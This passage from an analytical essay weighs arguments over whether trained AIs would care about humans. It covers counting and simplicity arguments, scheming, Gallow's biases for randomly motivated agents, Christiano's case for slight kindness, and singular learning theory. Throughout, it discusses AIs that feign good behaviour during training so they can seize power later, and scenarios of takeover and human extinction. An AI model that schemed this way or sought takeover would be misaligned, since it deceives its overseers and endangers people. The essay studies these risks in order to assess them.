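where *L*(*D*) is the length of the shortest program that fits the data, and *L*(*D*, *V*) is the length of the shortest program that fits the data and has human values as well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first program takes 1,000,000 bits and the second takes 1,000,050. The chance is then 2<sup>−50</sup>, even if human values would take 10,000 bits to write from scratch. The other 9,950 bits are already in any program that predicts human writing well, so they cancel, just as the 1,000 bits shared by safe and lethal plans cancelled in the lottery. The remaining 50 would connect what the program knows about human values to what it pursues.

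Nobody knows the real difference in length. Soares said he could see enough ways for a machine-learning model to turn out that specifying the right one would still take at least 100 bits. He imagined at least 33 or so settings, each with at least ten options, that all have to be right before the AI does anything valuable with the stars. Choosing one option out of ten takes about 3.3 bits, so 30 such settings take about 100 bits and 33 take about 110.

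Neither man thought these were the real odds. Soares explained that his figure describes alignment by default "in the very strongest sense", in which someone picks any model that performs well at some task and just hopes that it is aligned. He gave three reasons why the real chance is higher. Any attempt at alignment changes the situation completely. The settings might be correlated, so that getting one right tends to get others right too. And he might be wrong about which models training tends to find, as he thought Fernandez had been.

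Allowing for even a small chance of error greatly raises the estimate. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the 33 settings are the wrong way to think about training, and that in that case alignment by default has a 10% chance of working. The overall chance is then at least 0.1%, or about 2<sup>−10</sup>, compared with the original 2<sup>−100</sup>.

One critic in the comments argued that someone who has had to revise an estimate by thousands of orders of magnitude should distrust the method that produced it, and that calling a half-baked heuristic a "model" gives it undeserved weight. Others answered that the two men were only comparing intuitions. Soares said he had been trying to find out whether he and Fernandez disagreed about how much wider the range of possible programs is than the range of models that training can reach. That is a reasonable use for such numbers, but it means that Soares's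 confidence in disaster must have another basis. He says it does, because he thinks there are many hurdles and humanity will fail to clear at least one of them.

The calculation also gives the odds of getting all 33 of Soares's settings right, which is harder than getting an AI that lets people survive. A mind with one setting wrong might do nothing worthwhile with the stars and still leave the Earth alone. If only three of the settings determined whether an AI has some lasting concern for living people, the same reasoning would give a chance of one in 1,000 instead of one in 10<sup>33</sup>. Three is an arbitrary choice, and Soares would presumably choose a much larger number, since he thinks even a tiny amount of care is almost as hard to instil as full alignment. The dialogue's figures can't show whether he is right about that, because they are about human values as a whole.

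### The same count applied to addition

Fernandez and Soares also discussed whether the models that do well in training still vary so widely that a counting argument roughly works. A commenter replied that the same reasoning would have shown that the language model GPT-3 could never work, because more models get good training scores in useless ways than in useful ones.

Belrose and Pope develop this objection in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They respond to an argument about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can gain power and pursue other goals later. The argument is that almost any long-term goal could motivate a schemer, whereas an AI that does well in training without scheming needs fairly specific goals, so there are "more" possible schemers and training will probably produce one. Scheming differs from indifference to humans,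 since a schemer might care about people and an indifferent AI might never scheme. But the same inference is used to conclude that a trained AI probably won't value humans because few possible goals do.

Belrose and Pope apply this inference to a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 10,000 × 10,000, or 100 million, possible pairs of numbers, and 19,999 possible sums. A function can assign any of these sums to each pair, so there are 19,999<sup>100,000,000</sup> possible functions, a number with about 430 million digits. In the experiment they cite, the network was trained on only 992 examples. The number of functions that get all 992 right still has about 430 million digits, and nearly all of those functions give nonsense on the remaining pairs. Such networks do learn to add, although by the counting argument they should overfit, memorising their examples and failing on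 new ones.

Belrose and Pope report that Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that networks can represent the nonsense functions, by deliberately training networks that are nearly perfect on their training examples but no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training avoids these bad solutions even though they are often close by.

They say the counting argument fails because it relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. The rule works for dice only because people make them to land on each side equally often. It also gives contradictory answers depending on how we divide up the outcomes. For example, if we count only two outcomes, that an event happens and that it doesn't, then any event has a 50% chance.

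*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with Bertrand's paradox, which involves an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle. If we draw a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, how likely is it to be longer than a side of the triangle? If we choose the chord's two endpoints at random, the answer is 1/3. If we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, the answer is 1/2. If we choose the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc, the answer is 1/4. All three methods treat the possibilities equally, and the question has no answer until we specify how to draw the chord.

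The same thing happens with indifference to human survival. Its probability is zero if we draw a random point on a scale from hostility to care, and close to one if we draw a random goal from a list of all possible goals. We can't choose between these two methods by counting, because we need to know how training produces goals.

*Counting Arguments and AI*, an undated essay by Gyges, compares this kind of argument to one creationists make about biology. Creationists count the possible sequences of amino acids in a protein, observe that very few do anything useful, and conclude that nature could not have found the useful ones by chance. But neither natural selection nor AI training draws at random from all the possibilities.

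### Counting programs instead of functions

The best reply to Belrose and Pope is that they should have counted programs instead of functions. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher whose work they were partly criticising, pointed out that a great many programs compute any one function, because the simplest one can be padded with comments or other useless material. Simple functions leave more room for padding, so far more programs compute them than complex ones.

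In the addition example, a program that memorises the 992 answers has to store about 14.3 bits for each, or about 14,200 bits altogether. Suppose a program that really adds needs only 1,000 bits. If both kinds of program have the same amount of memory and can fill the rest with anything, the programs that add outnumber the programs that memorise by 2<sup>13,200</sup> to 1. Counting programs therefore predicts that the network will learn to add, which is what happens.

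Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, concludes in the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing. A mind design needs extra bits to specify a goal of helpfulness. A design that leaves the goal to chance needs fewer, and the leftover bits can specify any of a huge number of goals. In this form, the counting argument about goals still holds, and it doesn't imply that networks never generalise.

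One commenter responded by asking what the counting adds if we are already weighting goals by simplicity. For example, if a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, we can be confident that its bias is close to 0.6, even though almost all possible guesses about the bias are wrong. Another commenter replied that the number of options is multiplied by their weights, and that on every reasonable weighting most of the total still goes to goals we wouldn't want. That may be right, but nobody in the discussion calculated the weights. Carlsmith observes in his report on scheming that discussions of simplicity are often vague about what the word means and how training is supposed to favour it. Experiments are needed to determine how strongly real training favours simple solutions.

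Byrnes makes a stronger point, that learning to add differs from acquiring a goal. A network with the wrong rule for addition gets sums wrong, and training corrects the rule. But if an AI is capable enough to scheme, almost any goal gives it a reason to produce the right answers during training, so we can learn very little about its goal from those answers. Machine learning's success at generalising would then be good evidence about AIs' future abilities but not about their goals.

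This depends on the AI already being able to scheme while training is still shaping its goals. The commenter who raised the biased coin described an agent trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right rather than to get the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed this, although astronomically many other strange policies would also have fitted the new examples. Byrnes replied that such an agent is far too simple to scheme, and agreed that counting arguments give negligible evidence of doom if scheming is ruled out for other reasons. He also accepted that deception takes extra computation, which counts against it, though perhaps only a little.

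Belrose and Pope would question the idea of drawing a goal. They see an AI's goal as a summary of how it behaves rather than a separate part that training has to fill with the right content. They mention the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who worried that natural selection can't determine whether a frog is snapping at flies or at small black dots. They think natural selection never had to determine this, because a frog that catches flies wherever it is likely to live is aiming at the right thing in every way that matters in practice. Likewise, training only has to produce good behaviour in the situations an AI is likely to meet.

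The frog is a lot like the barn-painter, and the comparison shows where the disagreement lies. Whether the frog is after flies or black dots matters only when the pond contains black dots that aren't flies, such as pellets someone has thrown in. Developers can include an AI takeover in training only as a story or a simulation, so calling an AI's goal a summary of its behaviour doesn't tell us how it would behave once it had actually taken over the world. Belrose and Pope themselves list behaviour in unfamiliar situations among the major open questions.

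### Carlsmith's cautious version

Belrose and Pope took the argument about scheming from Carlsmith's report, but he doesn't fully endorse the version they attack. He calls that version the strict counting argument, and notes that training might actively favour the rarer kind of mind. He is more persuaded by what he calls the hazy counting argument. He reasons that there seem to be many ways for a model to be a schemer and still do well in training, so the possibility that training selects one deserves substantive weight unless there is some further reason to think it wouldn't. He admits that this argument is not especially principled.

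Belrose and Pope reply that the hazy argument has the same flaw, because it still spreads probability over a badly defined set of "ways". They add that people could have made a hazy argument for overfitting too, and it would have been wrong. They conclude that the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

Carlsmith answered with the example of Bob, who ate at a restaurant in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about Bob's tastes, we should think it fairly likely that he ate Chinese food. Suppose we then learn that Bob also went out the previous week, in a city with 1,000 cinemas and 100 golf courses, and played golf. A similar count would have favoured the cinema. We learn from this that Bob likes golf, but we learn little about where he eats. Similarly, Carlsmith thinks that networks' not overfitting doesn't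 by itself show that training disfavours schemers. To show that, one would need to identify the property that training favours and show that schemers lack it. He agrees that direct evidence about training would matter much more than any count.

Carlsmith is right that refuting an argument for a high probability does not establish a low one. If counting provides no evidence, our earlier estimate stands, and an estimate of 0.1% needs its own support. Belrose and Pope do offer some, based on the kinds of solutions that networks seem biased toward, but only very briefly. On the other hand, "substantive weight" is far from the near-certainty that Yudkowsky and Soares express, and the hazy argument doesn't justify that much confidence.

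Counting possible minds may settle little about whether a trained AI would be friendly. In a debate under *Counting arguments in AI safety*, one commenter thinks that friendly minds make up a vanishingly small share of possible minds under almost any reasonable way of describing them, and puts the chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly at about one in 10<sup>9,999</sup>. But the same commenter guesses that starting from a model trained on human writing raises the chance to about 20%, and that further training raises it to perhaps 50%. The commenter says these numbers are off-the-cuff, but they show that someone can accept an extreme count and still end up unsure, because the conclusion depends almost entirely on their estimate of what training does.

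The essay replies with an example from biology. Very few of the possible DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs. Most would make something like a blob of brain tissue. But evolution gives intelligent animals legs quite readily. We don't know how hard it is to set up a training process that produces AIs that leave people alive as readily as evolution produces legs. The essay accepts that counting arguments are some evidence, but says they should count for less the further they are from how developers actually train AI.

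### If an agent's desires really were random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts for the sake of argument the pessimists' assumption that an AI's desires are drawn at random, and asks what would follow. He imagines a perfectly rational superintelligent agent and represents its desires as a function that assigns each possible world a number, with higher numbers for worlds that satisfy the agent better. The desires are "sampled randomly" if three conditions hold. First, we expect every world to satisfy the agent equally well on average. Second, for each world, the agent is as likely to value it some amount above this average as the same amount below. Third, learning how much the agent values some worlds gives us no information about how much it values the others.

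In a single decision between any two actions, an agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either one. If one button wipes out humanity and the other doesn't, random desires alone give no reason to expect the agent to press one rather than the other. With more than two options the chances can differ, but the agent has at least a 1/2<sup>*n*−1</sup> chance of choosing any given one of *n* actions, so at least 25% for three actions. This assumes that the agent may care about which action it takes as well as what happens next. For example, an agent that wants to calculate digits of pi might not want to stop calculating in order to wipe out humanity.

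Gallow finds three biases. The first favours actions that leave less to chance. An action with only one possible outcome is worth whatever that outcome is worth to the agent, which could be very high or very low. An action with many possible outcomes is worth an average of their values, which tends to be middling. The more predictable action is therefore more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst. Gallow proves this for desires drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve).

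The second bias is towards keeping one's current desires. Suppose an agent can keep its desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them so that it will certainly choose *a*. It gets whichever of two worlds it likes better if it keeps them, and a third world if it changes them. If the values of all three come from the same distribution, each world is equally likely to be the best, so the agent keeps its desires two times out of three.

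The third bias is towards actions that leave more choices for later. If an agent can take one prize now or wait and choose from four others, and all five values again come from the same distribution, it waits with probability 4/5. This bias is different from a drive to survive, and can even favour risking death. Gallow describes an agent that can either stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which offers the same choice again if the agent lives. Other things being equal, an agent with random desires is more likely to play, because playing leaves more possible futures open.

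Gallow finds no general bias towards gaining resources, better technology or greater intelligence. He also thinks it is unclear whether the three biases he does find would lead an agent to kill people. Removing humans might make the future more predictable, but their resistance might make the attempt very unpredictable. A bias can also make an action more likely while leaving it improbable. People picking a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't pick either. Gallow concludes that the biases give at best weak support to the view that catastrophe is the default outcome. He also thinks it is fair to doubt the assumption that an AI's desires are drawn at random, since training an AI for a task might well make it want to do that task.

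His result is less reassuring for an agent that already has all the power, because that agent is choosing among worlds rather than between two buttons. Suppose it can bring about any of a million worlds, and people are alive in 1,000 of them. If the worlds' values all come from the same distribution, each world is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, so people survive with a probability of one in 1,000. The agent will almost always have a slight preference, on average, between worlds with people and worlds without them, and half the time it will favour the worlds with people. But this preference hardly affects which world it values most. The chance that people survive depends on the share of worlds that contain them, and that share depends on how we divide the future into worlds, which brings back Bertrand's problem.

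The condition that each world's value is independent of the others also matters a great deal. A trained AI might use a single concept of a person in its goals, which would raise or lower the values of all the worlds containing people at once. Suppose the million values come from a normal distribution, and some care for people raises the values of the 1,000 worlds containing people by one standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely values spread. The AI's favourite world would still contain people less than one time in ten. If the care raised those values by two standard deviations, the favourite world would contain people about four times in five.

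## The case that an AI would care about humans a little

Paul Christiano made the fullest case for incidental care in 2023, in comments under *But why would the AI kill us?* and then under a later essay by Soares, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. He disputes that an AI would care so little about people, one way or the other, that it would simply use them for their atoms. He still thinks an AI takeover could well kill billions of people and would probably be a mistake even if it didn't.

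He guesses that sparing people would take between a billionth and a trillionth of a very powerful AI's resources. If the AI would gain so little by killing everyone, even a very weak preference for humans to survive would outweigh the gain. Soares agreed that the case for doom needs a separate argument that AIs would be indifferent to human survival.

A trillionth is a very small share. The world economy produces roughly $100 trillion a year, and a trillionth of that is $100. Christiano thinks most human societies would spend far more than this on things like helping aliens, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. A mind can give something a trillionth of its resources even if that thing is far from its main concerns.

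Humans would also be unusually prominent in an AI's history, as the civilisation that created it, that it had dealt with from the start, and that seemed at first to be an important force in the world. Christiano sees many plausible ways for an AI to end up caring a little about such a civilisation, because preferences form through messy processes and most minds probably don't have simple, coherent preferences. He knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would make him confident that an AI wouldn't care at all.

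Yudkowsky and Soares use the same messiness to argue that an AI won't want what we want. Both conclusions could be true, because a mind with thousands of strange drives could be badly misaligned and still have one drive that favours keeping people alive.

But messy preferences could equally include a drive that works against people. One commenter asked Christiano why an AI with a trillionth of its preferences devoted to kindness wouldn't have another trillionth devoted to watching its enemies suffer. Christiano agreed that an AI might care about humans in ways that conflict with what humans want, and said he was only denying that it would be indifferent. His point about messy preferences is therefore a reason to doubt indifference, but not a reason to expect care over hostility. To expect care, we need some reason to think that training pushes an AI towards friendly preferences about people.

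### How people treat weaker creatures

Christiano uses "kindness" narrowly, to mean caring that existing weak agents get what they want. An agent's degree of kindness is roughly the share of its resources it would spend on this. An AI that wanted a universe full of happy beings, and replaced us with happier ones, would not be kind in this sense.

Christiano's main evidence is how people treat animals. He thinks we care a little about actual cows getting what they want. If we only liked how cows look, we could do better by replacing them with improved cow-shaped objects. People kill cows because it helps a good deal with some other goal, and they wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small benefit. He thinks humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on protecting the preferences of weak agents, though only a small part of that would go to cows. This is plausible, since a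 millionth of the world economy is about $100 million a year.

Critics answer that people spend far more on eating animals than on protecting them. That is true, and it shows that slight kindness does very little to protect a creature that is worth a lot dead. But if Christiano has guessed correctly how little a very powerful AI would lose by sparing humans, farm animals are a poor guide to how it would treat us.

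A more worrying objection is that human kindness varies enormously. Another commenter points out that our species produced both St Francis, who preached to animals, and people who have denied that animals can suffer, and that people's kindness often drops to zero outside their own group. Humanity spends money on almost everything because it contains billions of people with different concerns. Many copies of one AI model might vary much less, so a takeover by them would be more like giving all the power to one person. Still, most individuals would pass the test, since a trillionth of a $50,000 annual income is only five millionths of a cent.

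### Goals that would include some care

Care could get into an AI's goals in several ways. The simplest is for the AI to have many separate drives, one of which happens to concern people. Suppose it has *n* drives, and each has an independent chance *q* of including some care for humans. The chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If *q* is one in 1,000, an AI with 1,000 drives has about a 63% chance of caring about people, and one with 5,000 drives has more than a 99% chance. If 1,000 drives shared the AI's resources equally, the one that cared about people would control a thousandth of them, which is a billion times more than a trillionth. These illustrative figures show why Christiano thinks messier preferences make some kindness more likely. He adds that this depends on the parts of a mind's preferences not being closely correlated. If either all the drives included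 care or none did, the chance would stay at one in 1,000 however many drives there were.

Yudkowsky and Soares respond to this idea in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of their book's online resources. They agree that humans pick up preferences from almost anything. They expect at least one reader of their parable about aliens who care how many stones are in a nest to bring 41 stones indoors for a while to prove a point. But they suspect this is a human quirk, perhaps related to peer pressure and our tribal past, and they mostly guess that AIs won't acquire a preference for every concept in their training data. They note that an AI that did so without any bias towards the things people like would care about Hell about as much as Heaven.

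This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an AI will care about people just because it has read about them. It is less convincing about drives that come from rewards, because developers reward chatbots largely for responses that people like, and this favours some attitudes to people over others.

Such rewards could produce care as a proxy, something an AI comes to want because it accompanied success in training, as approving looks did for the barn-painter. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, from the same online resources, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that gradient descent, which adjusts a model's settings step by step to improve its score, tends to strengthen whatever most easily produces better behaviour. A model that scores higher for helping people might come to want their approval, gratitude or welfare. All these drives would be about people, but some would be much better for us than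 others.

Christiano lists several features of training that favour such proxies. Being kind to humans is a very good strategy for an AI in training. Models also learn to imitate humans, many of whom are kind, and they work among people who strongly expect them to seem kind. He thinks these pressures look stronger than those that made humans kind.

Training may also aim an AI's goals more accurately than evolution aimed ours. *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* discusses Yudkowsky's observation that our genes contain no concept of genetic fitness, which people took thousands of years to work out. A dog's genes also contain no concept of an ideal companion for humans, although breeders were selecting for something like it. The essay argues that gradient descent has proved far better than genetic selection at instilling such complex concepts. If so, an AI's goals may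 be closer to the ones its developers rewarded than what people want is to what evolution selected for.

Care could also be a constraint on how an AI acts. An AI might want to fill the galaxy with something of no interest to us, but have a rule against killing people in the process. One commenter suggests that the simplest version of kindness is to leave weak agents alone in their own surroundings with some resources to live on. An AI could do this without a theory of what is good for humans.

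Another commenter doubts that constraints would protect us for long. If a superintelligence's final goals have no place for people, the commenter expects it to find a way to a world without them that never requires it to do anything it counts as mean. Humans have wiped out many animals without setting out to harm them. This is a serious problem if the by-products of industry would kill people, because a rule against killing people on purpose would not stop an AI from boiling the oceans. The rule would have to cover deaths the AI could foresee, which makes it very similar to caring whether people live.

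A commenter on the notes by Greenblatt of Redwood Research describes an AI with a goal of this sort. It loses one unit of value for each person it kills, gains 1,000 for each star it uses for its own purposes, and gains 10 for each star it gives to humans. It would lose as much value by killing eight billion people as it would gain by using eight million stars. It would therefore slow its expansion slightly to keep people alive, but give them nothing beyond what they need to live.

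The commenter thinks such an AI is very unlikely, because a lot would have to go right for an AI to care about humans in a way that still works once it is superintelligent. If developers could manage that, the commenter expects there would be no takeover. But an AI could care a little about humans without having turned out as its developers intended. Christiano makes a similar point when he says that evolution made no deliberate effort to make humans kind. A takeover also counts much more against strong care than against slight care, because an AI that would give people a trillionth of its resources has nearly as much reason to seize power as one that would give them nothing.

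Greenblatt thinks slight kindness is quite likely. He compares this to humans meeting aliens, and says we probably wouldn't kill them all. In his notes he says AIs are substantially more likely than not to have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, though this includes payment from outside parties as well as care. He also warns that, because humans are so prominent in training, an AI might want to do something to them as bad as killing them. He thinks this is unlikely, partly because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably end up with something less specific than a preference about the people who happen to be alive now. But the same reasoning counts against care for living people, which is just as specific.

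### Petersen's argument from coherence

The philosopher Steve Petersen defends a stronger conclusion in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016). He argues that a superintelligence is more likely to be ethical than Bostrom thinks, because it would have to work out for itself what its goals mean.

Even the goal of making as many paperclips as possible is too vague to program. The programmer would have to decide whether staples count, whether a clip can be 20 nanometres long, and whether something still counts as a paperclip if no paper is left for it to hold. Nobody could settle all such questions in advance, so the AI would have to learn the answers. But learning requires a standard of success, and if an AI revises its final goal to meet some further standard, that standard seems to have been its real goal all along. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma, after David Hume's view that beliefs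 can't change what we want unless we already have some other goal.

Petersen proposes that an AI could fill in a vague goal by finding the version most coherent with everything else it believes and wants. Coherence, on his account, is too formal to count as a goal itself. A coherent agent also has to make plans that its future selves will carry out. Since software can be copied and altered, an AI would see no sharp line between its future self and a separate successor with the same purpose. Petersen argues that it would also see no sharp line between itself and the human designers whose project it is continuing. It would therefore interpret its goal in light of what they wanted, which was presumably useful paperclips and living people to use them. The designers' own goals are tied up with other people's in the same way, so the AI would end up trying to reconcile everyone's goals, which Petersen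 thinks comes close to ethical reasoning.

The step back to the designers is the hardest to accept. An AI has a clear reason to want its successors to share its goals, because they will then achieve what it wants. It has no matching reason to share its designers' goals, just as people who hope their children will continue their work don't always continue their parents' work. Petersen gives only about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical, because the argument relies on several steps that could each be wrong, and he excludes AIs with goals simple enough to specify completely in advance. But caring about humans a little requires less than being ethical, and it would be enough for the designers' wishes to slightly influence how the AI fills in its goals.

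### Kindness as an accident of evolution

The main objection to Christiano's case is that people are kind for reasons that don't apply to AIs. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, another part of their book's online resources, Yudkowsky and Soares guess at where empathy came from. Our ancestors needed to predict one another to tell friends from enemies. Brains are hard to predict, but each ancestor could use its own very similar brain as a model. Evolution therefore produced a way of pretending to be someone else, without fully separating the pretence from the pretender's own feelings. This is why we wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe.

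An AI can't take this shortcut because it doesn't start out with a brain like ours. It has no toes and no pain signals, so it has to learn about human pain as a fact about something unlike itself. Yudkowsky and Soares compare people who expect AIs to be kind with someone who has only seen biological arms and expects a robot arm to be full of blood. Evolution used blood to power arms, but an engineer can use electricity.

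They think later accidents mattered too. Friendship, family love and romantic love blurred together into a general goodwill, at a time when our ancestors weren't clever enough to work out explicitly whom it was useful to help. Culture then extended that goodwill to more people. They argue, for example, that the belief that God had made everyone helped to end slavery. They would be saddened but not shocked to find that only 1% of intelligent aliens cared about outsiders like us. They think an AI that grew by solving artificial problems and predicting human text would be much less likely to care.

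*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* adds that natural selection had to fit its instructions for building a whole person into about 750 megabytes of DNA. Looking like good friends was useful to our ancestors, and genes that make someone a real friend are a simpler way to achieve this than genes that encode a complete guide to faking it. Gradient descent adjusts every setting in a model directly and can store a vast number of patterns of conversation. It has less need of the simple solution, so it could make a model act friendly without making it a real friend.

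The more strongly training favours simple solutions, the more likely it is that a model that behaves kindly has learned a general concern for humans, because that concern is simpler than a large collection of tricks. In the earlier arguments about plans and goals, the preference for simplicity counted against care, because care took extra bits to specify.

Some people think kindness is too useful to be an accident. Soares rejects this view in *niceness is unnatural*, but he describes the evidence for it. Sociopathy hasn't spread through the whole human population, apparently because people can often spot those who only pretend to care, and the pretenders do worse as a result. Soares replies that a mind could win trust in other ways, such as building up a record of honesty, letting others inspect its thoughts, or merging completely with its allies. He also thinks an AI might discard whatever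 niceness it had. For example, it might notice that it is nice only when a smiling human is in front of its camera, and resolve the inconsistency by dropping the niceness altogether instead of extending it to everyone.

Christiano doesn't think these explanations of human kindness set humans apart from AIs. If human kindness is a misfiring of instincts for helping relatives, an AI's training could misfire in its own way. If it comes from the crude way genes build brains, machine learning is crude too, and nobody has shown that only the genetic kind of crudeness leads to kindness. People can also tell relatives from strangers and the powerful from the weak, yet they care a little about all of them, so kindness can't just be a failure to tell them apart.

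Christiano also objects to Yudkowsky's explanation of human kindness as the result of a long list of accidents. He counts about ten, including the need to trade favours, the use of empathy to model others, and the influence of religion. He says that each seems to add some kindness by itself. If so, other minds probably have different accidents that also add some, and a mind with no kindness at all would be unusual.

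The strength of this objection depends on how the accidents combine. Suppose there are ten, and another kind of mind has an independent 50% chance of having each one. The chance that it is at least slightly kind is 99.9% if any one accident is enough to produce a little kindness, but 0.1% if all ten are needed. Full human kindness probably did need most of its history, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view that it won't appear again by chance. It is much less clear that a trillionth as much kindness needs more than one or two of these accidents.

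Christiano takes more seriously the argument that training could remove kindness from AIs even though evolution left it in humans. Evolution shaped our motives while our ancestors were still not very intelligent, and it hasn't had long to remove the kindness that clever people could do without. AI developers, however, continue to train their systems as they become more capable. Christiano thinks this matters only if kindness lowers an AI's score in training, and tiny amounts of kindness would rarely do so. But he agrees that an AI trained for long enough on tasks where kindness was a real handicap would eventually stop being kind.

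### What one example can show

Humans are the only minds of this kind we have observed, and one example may seem too few to support any conclusion about AIs. Some critics also suspect that we may think kindness is common among minds only because we happen to have it. This would be a Texas sharpshooter fallacy, named after a man who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the hole.

Christiano answers that any species about to build a powerful AI, kind or not, would wonder whether the AI would kill it, so we didn't choose the question because humans are kind. If we had noticed that humans like art and predicted that AIs would too, we would have been choosing a trait because humans have it. His answer seems mostly right, although a species probably has to be fairly cooperative to build an AI at all, so our example may not be typical of minds in general.

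A single example can also be strong evidence against the claim that something is extremely rare. Someone might be 90% sure that only one type of mind in a million is kind, and give a 10% chance that half of them are. They then learn that humans are kind. This had a probability of one in a million under the first theory and one in two under the second, so the odds are now about 55,000 to one in favour of the second.

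However, this doesn't refute Yudkowsky and Soares. A third theory is that kindness is fairly common among social animals with a history like ours but almost never arises in trained AIs. It predicts kind humans just as well as the theory that half of all minds are kind, so we can't decide between the two by observing humans. The human example is good evidence that kindness isn't a one-in-a-million accident, but it is much weaker evidence about AIs, because their kindness depends on whether their training has its own way of producing it.

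### Where the burden of proof lies

Someone who is nearly certain that AIs won't care about people at all has to rule out every such route, not just the one that made humans kind. Learned drives, constraints on conduct, proxies from training and habits absorbed from human writing would all have to fail to produce lasting care. Yudkowsky and Soares give reasons to doubt several of these, but their reasons are mostly about how humans became kind, and they have no detailed account of how training forms an AI's preferences. Christiano thinks such arguments could lower the chance of slight care to about 50%, but not to 10%.

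The optimists haven't shown that care is likely either. They can point to plausible ways it could arise, but they too lack a detailed account of training, and their argument from messy preferences allows for hostility as well as care. The evidence so far supports being unsure, which weakens claims of near-certainty more than claims that care is possible.

Soares is closer to this position than his public warnings suggest. He told Christiano he thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans", but he expects it would then build an improved imitation of humans and let the originals die. So he and Christiano disagree more about what the AI would care about than about whether it would care about anything at all.

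Someone deciding whether to build such an AI faces a different burden of proof. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers should want a method that reliably avoids human extinction, and that a fair chance of the AI happening to care a little falls far short of that. Christiano agrees that a takeover would be far too dangerous to risk, and he doesn't think the case against allowing one depends on the claim that everyone would die.

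## Whether training picks the simplest solution that works

The argument from random plans and the argument from counting minds both treat the result of training as a draw from everything that would work, with shorter options more likely. Researchers have tested this assumption on real neural networks, and it fits better than one might expect. But "short" may mean something very different for a network than it does in a programming language, and reinforcement learning adds pressures that have little to do with length.

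### Why random settings tend to give simple functions

A network's settings, or parameters, determine which output it gives for each input, and so which function it computes. Many different combinations of settings can produce the same function. If far more combinations produce some functions than others, picking a combination at random will usually give one of those functions, even without a rule that favours them.

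A single artificial neuron is enough to show this. It has two inputs, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, each either 0 or 1, and it switches on if

*w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + *b* > 0.

Suppose we pick *w*<sub>1</sub>, *w*<sub>2</sub> and *b* at random between −1 and 1. The probability that the neuron stays off for every input is 13/48, or about 27%. The probability that it switches on only when both inputs are 1 is 1/48, or about 2%. The second function is less likely because it requires the two weights to outweigh *b* together but not individually.

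Now suppose the training data includes two cases where the neuron has to stay off: when both inputs are 0, and when only the first is 1. Four functions fit, since the neuron could be on or off for each of the two remaining input combinations. "Always off" has a 25% chance if we count functions, but a chance of 13/18, or 72%, if we count settings.

Picking settings at random and keeping the first that fit the data is the rejection sampling of Bensinger's lottery, applied to networks instead of plans. Statisticians call it sampling from a Bayesian posterior. If *V*(*f*) is the share of all settings that compute the function *f*, then

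P(*f* given the data) = *V*(*f*) / (the sum of *V*(*g*) over all functions *g* that fit the data).

Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues argued in 2018 that *V* is much larger for simple functions in ordinary networks too. In 2020 Chris Mingard and colleagues compared gradient descent with this kind of sampling, and concluded that gradient descent finds each function roughly as often as sampling does. Carlsmith, who says he hasn't looked into this research in any depth, mentions later work by Mingard that links the bias to a theorem called the Levin bound, which predicts that random settings will favour simple functions. He finds another explanation more compelling, which is that a network that does one job with fewer parameters has more left for other jobs, so it should get a better score.

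These findings help explain why the networks that Belrose and Pope discuss learn to add. They also lend some support to using a simplicity prior to think about trained AIs, but the evidence is about functions such as sorting images, and nobody has measured *V* for goals.

### Fit against complexity

Singular learning theory is a mathematical account of models in which many settings compute the same function. In *Singular learning theory and bridging from ML to brain emulations*, a dialogue with the writer kave, Garrett Baker gives its central formula. A group of similar solutions has a "free energy" of roughly

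*F* = *nL* + *λ* log *n*,

where *n* is the number of training examples and *L* is the average error on them. The number *λ* measures how precisely the settings have to be right, and Baker suggests thinking of it as complexity. Bayesian sampling mostly ends up in the group with the lowest *F*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crude solution has an error of 0.10 and a *λ* of 10, while an accurate one has an error of 0.05 and a *λ* of 50. The crude solution has the lower free energy with 1,000 examples (169 against 395), but the accurate one has the lower free energy with 10,000 (961 against 1,092).

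The penalty for complexity grows with the logarithm of the amount of data, while the benefit of a better fit grows in proportion to it. Suppose that some concern for people adds 1 to an AI's *λ*, and that training uses a trillion examples. The penalty is then about 27.6, and the concern would offset it by reducing the average error by only about 28 trillionths. But if the concern doesn't improve the fit at all, the odds against it are a trillion to one.

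Simplicity therefore matters most where two solutions fit the training data equally well. This weakens the hope that a vast amount of data will produce care for people by itself, because no training example shows what an AI does after a real takeover. However, concern for people might improve an AI's score on many ordinary tasks, and the data would then strongly favour it.

Baker admits that the theory can't yet describe the training process well. It describes how the favoured solution changes as data accumulates, but not how a network gets from one solution to another.

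### Solutions that training can reach

Gradient descent starts from one random point and takes small steps that each reduce the error, which isn't really sampling. *a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory* argues that this kind of local search ends far from the best possible settings. Many training runs end with similar errors, which the essay attributes to the law of large numbers. Each run picks up a random selection of useful structures, and the totals come out about the same.

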